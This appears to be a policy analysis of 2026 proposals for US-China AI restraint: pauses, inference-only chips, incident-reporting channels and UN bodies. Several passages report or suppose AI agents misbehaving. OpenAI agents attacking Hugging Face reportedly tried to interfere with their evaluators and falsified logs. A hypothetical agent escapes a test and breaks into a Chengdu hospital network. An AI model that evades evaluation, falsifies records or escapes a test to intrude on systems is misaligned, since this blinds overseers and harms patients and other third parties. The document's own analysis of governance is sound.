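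Even with the pause, the economy would change very fast. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Plan A would delay superintelligence but do little to protect workers from the AI that comes before it.

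The AI Futures Project also considered a complete and permanent halt, which it calls Plan S, and rejected it. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives two reasons. Such a halt would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race when relations were even worse. The longer it lasted, the more likely someone would be to build superintelligence in secret.

Scher and colleagues want to halt development well before the point that Plan A chooses. They consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on advanced AI for alignment research, because the models doing the research may themselves be misaligned. Halting at a higher capability level also leaves less time to catch a violator. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, argues that better models speed up the development of their successors, so a violator would have less progress left to make and better tools for making it. A country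 with genius-level models might need only months to go further. If Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within 6 to 12 months, Plan A's 2029 agreement would also come too late.

Governments would give up less under Plan A than under the draft treaty. They would get most of the economic benefits before the pause, and the pause would have a purpose and a planned end. Plan A is probably easier to sign but more dangerous to rely on.

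### Chips that can only run existing models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed pausing frontier AI development by changing which chips are made. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models to answer questions or do tasks. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause could last about ten years if both the United States and China took part.

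To answer a question, a chip passes data forward through a model whose parameters stay fixed. To train a model, the chip must also work backwards through it to calculate how each parameter should change, then update the parameters, and do this repeatedly. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and it could also block any model that had not passed a safety test.

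The strictest version would build one approved model into a chip's circuits. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three members of the group note that such chips already exist but are not very attractive, because developers replace their models so often. A pause would remove that drawback.

Many of today's inference chips would not be good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that users could probably adapt some of them for training with little effort, as one blogger did with Amazon's Inferentia. Designers would have to make new chips deliberately bad at training, which the report rates as moderately feasible and expects to take one to four years. If factories stopped making training chips before the replacements were ready, the supply of new AI chips would stop for a time.

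Nvidia and its competitors would have to abandon their main products, and Taiwan's TSMC would have to stop manufacturing them. The Dutch and German governments could help by controlling the sale of ASML's most advanced lithography machines and Zeiss's mirrors, which nobody else makes. Japan and South Korea could do the same with their materials and memory. China would have to stop Huawei from making training chips. Outsiders would find this step the hardest to enforce, because China has come closest to a complete supply chain of its own. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. If China refused to stop, it could therefore continue, but more slowly.

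The main attraction of the inference-only plan is that it would eventually make cheating slow. Under the draft treaty, a country that violated the agreement would still have data centres full of training chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and say that if those chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The inference-only plan would achieve most of that delay while letting people keep using AI.

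Reaching that position would take years, however, and in the meantime governments would have to register the old chips, check that nobody was training on them and gradually retire them. The plan would leave some training chips for research, in internationally governed "scientific preserves" whose work would be open to inspection.

### How an agreement would end

An agreement to halt or limit frontier development may be hard to reach if nobody knows how to end it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only set out how a single country may leave.

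A fixed term is the simplest way to decide when an agreement should end, since nobody can dispute the date. But companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing for rapid development afterwards. Ending the agreement when researchers have evidence of safety would fit its purpose better, but governments would have to decide what counts as evidence. Finke considers a council of experts, and warns that governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most. Companies that stood to profit from an early end would also pressure the council.

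Finke recommends combining the two. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because no one had built a frontier data centre faster than that, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

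A joint project could also take over development when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one condition for lifting the limits they propose. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together and use access to chips as an incentive to cooperate. But this project would leave China out, so Beijing would probably see it as a continuation of the race. A joint project could follow a US-China halt only if China were a full partner.

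When the agreement should end depends on what each side wants from it. If the United States and China both mainly fear losing control of AI, good evidence of alignment could satisfy them. If China mainly fears American military dominance, the same evidence would make it more anxious, because a controllable superintelligence is a better weapon. The two governments could sign the same limits for different reasons and then be unable to agree on when to lift them.

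The last months of an agreement may also be its most dangerous. If a long halt eroded the American lead, the two countries would restart nearly level. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that is when the temptation to sprint is greatest. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce the danger because neither side could gain much from any single step.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

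On the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3 percent, Intel's by 6 percent and those of SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, by 11 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). A binding halt would presumably cost investors more than talk of one did. But Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a pause to slow AI companies' growth only slightly, because they could keep selling their current models.

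A pause might also delay new medicines, an objection that came up in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, and this harm could be much larger than the financial cost. Supporters reply that a delay only postpones these benefits, while extinction would end them. A rough calculation supports this reply for short pauses but not always for long ones. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented all those deaths from its first day, which is a very generous assumption, an 18-month delay would lead to about 90 million deaths, roughly the expected toll of a 1 percent chance of extinction. A ten-year delay would be equivalent to a chance of about 7 percent, and a 20-year delay to almost 15 percent.

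If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a ten-year pause would have to remove nearly three-quarters of that risk to save more lives than it lost, and a 20-year pause could not do so. Both more realistic hopes for medicine and counting future generations would make the case for a pause much stronger. But justifying a halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues may want, still requires either a high estimate of the risk or strong concern for people not yet born.

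Critics also fear that a halt would concentrate power. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to shape regulation to keep competitors out. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects to companies judging the risks of their own products. A ban on new frontier models would favour whoever owned the best existing ones. The Mint article concedes that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Price controls or compulsory licensing of the frozen models could help, though none of the three designs explains how either would work across borders.

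Governments would gain power too, because they would monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a strong answer if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is far off, the surveillance would not prevent any real danger. Limits on what inspectors may record would matter most in China and Russia, where no independent courts could enforce them.

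### Old chips and better algorithms

Every design for an agreement has to deal with existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s fairly easily, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. If governments could not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this would also end the income from running existing models, making restraint much more expensive.

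Better algorithms are a greater threat to a long agreement. Fithian says that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model. If algorithms kept improving as fast as they have, two chips could train the same model in the same time after ten years. Even if the computing needed fell by only a third each year, fewer than 2,000 chips would be enough. The Mint article accepts that the length of the pause depends on how fast algorithms improve. A pause would slow that improvement, but nobody knows by how much. A ten-year halt on training chips would therefore probably also need some restriction on research, which is the draft treaty's least popular rule.

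Developers can also get more from a small model by letting it work for longer on each task. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer might reach it with 10²⁴, the draft treaty's limit, by using more computing each time the model runs. A pause that allowed inference-only chips would be more exposed to this problem, because factories would keep producing them throughout. Regulators would have to limit how people ran the approved models, particularly for AI research.

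The draft treaty may already be partly out of date. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that a halt must come before AI can do a substantial part of AI research, because controls on training would not be enough after that. Amodei now says recursive self-improvement is the main reason for the recent acceleration. If he is right, an agreement signed today would need limits on the use of existing models from the start.

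### Why both governments refuse

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the country was at least a year ahead of China, about twice the lead that most tests suggest. A president who believes that will see a halt as giving up a victory. Trump also has less freedom to make a deal since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, an analyst said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

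China has not offered a halt either. At their November meeting Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that Beijing had threatened to retaliate against the new American chip rules that week. Chinese intelligence officials have warned that American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 endanger China's infrastructure, according to ynet's *עמק הסיליקון רוצה לבלום את ה-AI. טראמפ וסין מסרבים לעצור*. That fear could lead Beijing towards a treaty, but it gives Beijing at least as much reason to try to catch up.

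Supporters reply that political will can change quickly. Holliday thinks it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure, and Scher and colleagues want the text of an agreement ready for that moment. But an attack might instead lead governments to speed up development if each blamed the other for it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is sympathetic to restraint and accepts that political will might change dramatically, but presents domestic regulation as more promising than international agreements.

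The United States could take a first step without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary ban on improving frontier models, during which American companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing ones. The United States could invite Chinese inspectors to watch. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside the laboratories could probably already check such limits. China's response to an actual pause would be better evidence of what it wants than anything its officials have said so far.

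## The view that rivals should agree only on accidents and military limits

The United States and China both refuse to halt AI development, but in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Some specialists think the two governments can manage only steps of this size for now. These specialists would seek agreement on testing models, reporting accidents and keeping people in charge of certain military decisions, without trying to change the pace of development.

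### Why rivals might agree on accidents

A country can want to win the AI race and still want to avoid accidents. If an American AI agent shut down part of China's power grid by mistake, China would suffer the damage, and the United States might face retaliation for an attack nobody ordered. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was an accident.

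Cheating also does less harm under a modest agreement. A state that secretly breaks a limit on training might gain a lasting lead over a rival that keeps to it, whereas failing to report an accident leaves the rival roughly where it would have been with no agreement. Governments therefore do not need to trust each other much before signing.

The American and Chinese armed forces already have rules for avoiding accidents at sea. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review these rules, which cover encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The rules don't limit how many ships either country builds. The meeting took place in the same week that Washington tightened its chip rules, so talks about accidents can apparently continue during disputes over competition.

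However, American willingness to talk may depend on being ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, said in May that he did not think they would be happening if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A lead is a poor basis for a lasting arrangement. If Washington is willing to talk only while it is ahead, it may abandon the talks as China catches up, even though two nearly equal rivals would be most tempted to cut corners.

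### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes the most developed version of the modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He expects each country to make its AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments would help each other by sharing ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. They would also explain their safeguards to each other, because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will assume there are none.

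The explanations would not prove that either side was keeping its word. Sheehan argues that officials who have thought hard about a risk can discuss it in more detail than those who have not. Dialogue therefore gives each side useful evidence of how well the other understands a risk. The evidence is limited because a government can fully understand a risk and still decide to take it.

Sharing tests also carries risks, because a test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement. His Carnegie colleague Singer (2026) suggests in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States and China could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that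 try to make a model misbehave before its release. They should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or the specialised biological knowledge involved.

China also has something to contribute. Sheehan points to its system for registering and testing models, which he thinks did not dramatically slow innovation. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's.

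Governments acting out of self-interest will not take every worthwhile safety measure, because some of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a measure imposes a loss of 3 units on the country that takes it, but prevents expected losses of 2 units at home and 2 abroad. The measure is worthwhile overall, but a government that counts only its own losses will not take it. If the other country shared its methods and the loss from taking the measure fell to 1.5, self-interest would be enough. Parallel safety therefore suits undemanding measures that mainly protect the country taking them. It is much less likely to produce the demanding measures that would slow the race, such as holding back a model for several months.

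Sheehan and Singer reject any deal in which the United States loosens its chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan argues that safety work done as a reluctant concession will not succeed, and that the United States should walk away if a concession is all that China wants to discuss. This argument is persuasive for research, which depends on effort and goodwill, but less so for simple duties such as reporting accidents. If China reported an accident within a day only because it had received something in return, the report would still be useful.

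### Agreed warning signs and brakes

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a more demanding proposal. Wagman is a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on signs that a catastrophic capability is approaching, and on which development work would slow or pause if those signs appeared before safeguards were ready. They would not negotiate how fast AI should advance.

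Her possible signs include:

- a rapid rise in how much AI research AI models do by themselves
- increasingly skilful attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of compute
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what a model is doing.

An agreement to slow AI development only if AI becomes dangerous has an advantage over a fixed limit on the pace of development, because it places almost no burden on governments while AI stays safe. A government that considers the danger remote should be willing to sign, since it expects never to have to slow down.

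But some of the signs may have appeared already. Amodei attributes the faster progress of 2026 mainly to AI's role in building its successors, and Wagman notes that the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If those count, the brakes would apply on the day of signing, and they would affect American companies first because their models are the most advanced. Washington would then face the same sacrifice it refuses to make in a halt. Setting the thresholds higher would avoid this problem but leave less time to act.

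The signs would also need to be defined in numbers. There is no agreed way to measure what share of research an AI model does, and a phrase such as "faster than safeguards can keep up" would let each government decide that its own safeguards were adequate. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims only to make cheating risky and expensive. Unlike most parallel safety measures, her plan could slow the race, but it would need much of the monitoring that a halt needs.

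### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer, who considers the meeting a failure, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. A Chinese radio report, carried by 24 Chasa as *Радио Китай: Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, called the exchange constructive but mentioned Beijing's objection to American restrictions.

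A narrower and more successful step followed on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that the White House announced this and that the official Chinese summary echoed it. The two leaders also called for a prudent approach to military AI.

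The Lima statement probably required little of either leader, since neither would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It covers only that decision. An AI model analysing radar data could still produce a false warning of incoming missiles, and a president would have minutes to decide whether to believe it. The statement included no way to check compliance, and it was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow.

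### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the official talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Sheehan, the two governments also agreed after the summit to set up an official dialogue on AI. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that their new Board of Trade was meant for "non-sensitive goods", which excluded AI and advanced chips.

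In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang said the Beijing summit had achieved almost nothing on science and technology. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought it had helped to move AI into a more practical framework for talks. Both views are fair, because the summit produced little on AI beyond a promise to talk.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new dialogue in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It was part of regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi then approved both the dialogue and the incident channel at their summit, which ended on 25 September.

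The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Berkowitz (2026) summarises the American account in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and The Straits Times quotes the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
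| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The last Chinese phrase comes from a ministry statement, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, that neither adopted nor rejected the American term. The difference is probably harmless, since both names cover AI in general. The two accounts share more serious omissions. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House also gave no date for it to start, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

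Putting the dialogue under the trade consultations gives it senior leaders and regular meetings, but also makes the bargaining Sheehan warns against more likely. The same officials discuss AI accidents, tariffs and rare earths, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

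Bessent set out American aims for the next round in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and warned against illusions about their differences. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier suggested later rounds might cover uncontrolled AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

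Chinese aims were in some ways more ambitious. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists three subjects for the November talks. The first is a common way of grading AI risks, including a definition of "major risk". The second is a set of rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The third is bringing more countries into the discussion. Penalties for failing to report would make the channel much closer to a binding agreement than anything Bessent described. But the article is commentary rather than a negotiating text, and Beijing could drop the idea once the talks turned to details.

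Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. That makes the understanding weaker than the one reached in Lima, which both governments published, but it is broader because the Lima understanding covered only nuclear weapons.

Its meaning depends on which of Bessent's sentences one uses. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes three versions from the same interview:

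- People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Suppose a general approves a drone offensive on Monday, and the drones choose their own targets for the rest of the week. The third version allows this and the first forbids it. Under the second, the answer depends on whether a single strike counts as major. The third would fit most easily with American plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Until the two governments put one version in writing, each can choose the one that suits its weapons.

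American law could settle part of the question. Frudd mentions two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the use of military AI. Congress has passed neither. A law would bind American forces more firmly than an unwritten understanding, and Chinese officials could read it for themselves.

Trump's own remarks are vaguer, and he named no specific rule that the two countries would adopt. He spoke of "joint guardrails" on 20 November, and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. But at the summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

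It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 21 November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. Three days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. Both reports predate the 27th, so they show only that the round was planned.

### The meeting with Putin

Later on 19 November, Trump and Xi held a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin, the first between the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. In a four-point joint declaration, they said their countries would work to reform the United Nations, supply more refined fuel and oppose what they see as abuses by the International Criminal Court. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks.

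The declaration does not mention AI. Newsbomb's *Η κοινή ανακοίνωση Κίνας, Ρωσίας, ΗΠΑ* prints the full text and notes the omission. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the text contains no such pledge. Differences between national versions can't explain the discrepancy, because *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) found that all three governments published similar versions, differing mainly in the order of the names.

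Even the nuclear pledge has no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers. This could matter more for AI than the pledge if the others accept it. Russia already uses AI-equipped drones in battle but is not part of the US-China channel. With a three-way mechanism, the powers could at least warn each other if a weapon malfunctioned near a border.

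### How an incident channel would work

The channel would depend mainly on incident reporting within each country, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident it has not heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that California could go first.

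The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo suggests a lower threshold that would cover any AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A low threshold would produce more warnings, including some about near misses that both sides could learn from. It would also expose more of each side's failures, so governments will probably prefer a high one.

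Technical staff in existing AI safety institutes or new offices would have to run the channel. They would handle most notices themselves. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says an incident should reach the two leaders quickly if it affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

An American company's AI agent could escape from a test and break into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, causing the hospital to lose access to its patient records and cancel operations. In a milder case, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data, but Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack.

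With a working channel, the company would detect the escape, stop the agent and report to an American agency within hours. The agency's staff would confirm that the case met the threshold and send their Chinese counterparts the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses the agent had used and instructions for blocking any copies. Chinese staff would compare this information with the hospital's records. If the details matched, they could tell their superiors that the intrusion was probably an accident, and the hospital could begin repairs.

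The first step is the most likely to fail. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. If the Chengdu agent did the same, the company might not know for days that it was responsible, and China would investigate without having been warned.

A report of an accident is useful only if an attacker would find it hard to fake. Suppose China initially thinks a deliberate American attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects the United States to report a real accident 80 percent of the time, and to disguise an attack as an accident 20 percent of the time. After a report, its estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If no report comes, the estimate rises to 80 percent. If China believed the Americans would disguise an attack 80 percent of the time, a report would not change its estimate. Evidence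 that China can check, such as matching records, is therefore far more useful than an assurance.

The calculation also shows that silence, which means little before the channel exists, would look like guilt afterwards, even if the company had simply failed to notice what its agent did. The two governments could reduce the danger of misreading silence by letting the country that suffers the damage ask first, and by allowing an answer such as "we are checking".

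Protecting secrets would also be difficult, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on it. In the Chengdu case, the hospital needs to know which software flaw the agent used, but American hospitals may have the same flaw, and telling Beijing would let Chinese hackers exploit it. The agency could tell the software's maker first and give China the details once a repair was ready. It would not need to share the model or explain how the company had trained it.

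The channel would work worst for open-weight models. If a criminal group in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer could not see it happen and would have nothing to report. Most early warnings would therefore probably come from American companies, which run most of their best models on their own systems. Washington might conclude that Beijing was hiding accidents that Beijing did not know about.

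### Whether modest steps slow anything

An incident channel would not delay any new capability, and a shared testing standard would cause only a short delay. If both countries required a month of tests before release, the public would get each model up to a month later, but developers could meanwhile use the model themselves and start training the next one. The understanding on human control might slow the adoption of some weapons, but only if the two governments agreed to the strict version. Of the steps described here, only Wagman's brakes could delay frontier models by months.

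Modest steps can make the AI race safer without slowing it. Suppose AI causes two serious cross-border incidents a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of starting a crisis between governments. Over five years, the chance of at least one crisis is about 40 percent. If a communication channel between governments cut the risk from each incident to 2 percent, the five-year chance would fall to about 18 percent, a large reduction for an inexpensive measure.

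That gain could disappear if AI development keeps accelerating. If there were two incidents in the first year and the number doubled every year, there would be 62 over five years. Even with the channel, the chance of at least one crisis would be about 71 percent. The channel makes each accident less dangerous but doesn't make accidents less frequent. Better testing might reduce the number, if the tests improved as fast as the models.

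Supporters of modest steps also hope these will lead to limits. Sisson thinks even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Some of the work would carry over, because a limit on dangerous models would need the same definitions of risk and reporting laws, as well as people on both sides who already knew each other. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go only slightly further than shared tests, and they could block the release of a model that failed them.

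Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more doubtful. At a council panel reported by VOA, he said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought dialogue could be a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading an opponent. If he is right, the two governments may keep meeting for years without agreeing on limits, and could use the meetings as a reason not to do more. Preparation would matter most if a serious accident suddenly changed what they were willing to accept, because they would have only weeks to write the rules.

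Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither country would have to slow AI development to set a start date for the channel, agree on a written definition of an incident and name an office at each end. If they cannot agree even on these steps, a limit on development is much further away.

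## The view that wider institutions and smaller powers can restrain the race

Most governments are not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, although AI accidents and AI weapons could harm their citizens too. Some diplomats and campaigners want institutions with wider membership to set the rules, with help from middle powers. These are countries, such as Japan and South Korea, that cannot dominate AI but control things the leading countries need. Several such institutions exist, but by late 2026 none had limited what any country may build.

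### The case for wider rules

An agreement between the two leading countries could protect only them. The planned incident channel, for example, would not require either country to warn Kenya or Brazil if an AI agent got into a hospital network there. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release, argues that the countries most exposed to AI have had the least say in the rules.

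Excluded countries could also undermine an agreement by hosting data centres for companies that want to escape its limits. They would be more likely to turn those companies away if they had helped write the rules and received something in return.

Wider rules might also outlast the leaders who agree to them. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 under Joe Biden and against a similar one in 2025 under Donald Trump, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. An understanding that depends on Trump and Xi could disappear just as quickly. A treaty among a hundred states would survive one member's departure, and a later president could rejoin it. But a treaty on frontier AI would restrain very little while the United States was outside it.

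These arguments had their largest audience at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *Statement*. On 21 September a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards on AI were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. That request needs the agreement of the United States, China and Russia, which are all in the race and can each veto the council's decisions.

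### What the existing bodies can do

Of the main international efforts on AI, only the UN weapons convention was seriously considering binding limits in 2026.

| Body | Which of the five countries take part | What it can bind them to | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | None directly, since its experts do not represent governments | Nothing | A preliminary report |
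| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all five | Nothing | One meeting |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and Russia | No known limits on AI | A founding agreement |
| UN weapons convention | All five | Protocols that they choose to accept | Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons |
| REAIM summits on military AI | All but Russia | Nothing | Three declarations |
| Hiroshima AI Process | United States and Japan, with South Korea as a supporter | Nothing | A code of conduct for companies |
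| Network of AI safety institutes | United States, Japan and South Korea | Nothing | Joint tests of models |

The UN panel is supposed to give all governments the same evidence about AI. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports their warning that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The panel cannot fix that problem by itself, because it has no power to inspect companies' unreleased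 models.

Governments are meant to discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the meeting attracted representatives of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants. The dialogue will meet again in New York in 2027. If Amodei's fears about swarms of AI agents are justified, an annual meeting is far too slow. The dialogue also covers only civilian AI, although Guterres told the delegates that the same models and chips were already on the battlefield.

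Many of the governments at the dialogue may not want a slowdown. In consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, called the risks very real but said that governments should not "stop the innovation". A vote of all 193 UN members on AI might therefore produce a demand for wider access to it. That is a reasonable aim for poor countries, but it would do nothing to slow the leaders.

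That week the UN also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Stokel-Walker notes that its task is to expand access and build trust rather than to regulate, and that it has no members from civil society.

### China's organisation

Xi's new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is based in Shanghai. Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in Putin's office, to sign the founding agreement on 16 July, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Other founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. The United States, Britain and the European Union did not join, and Chinese accounts of the signing do not mention Japan or South Korea.

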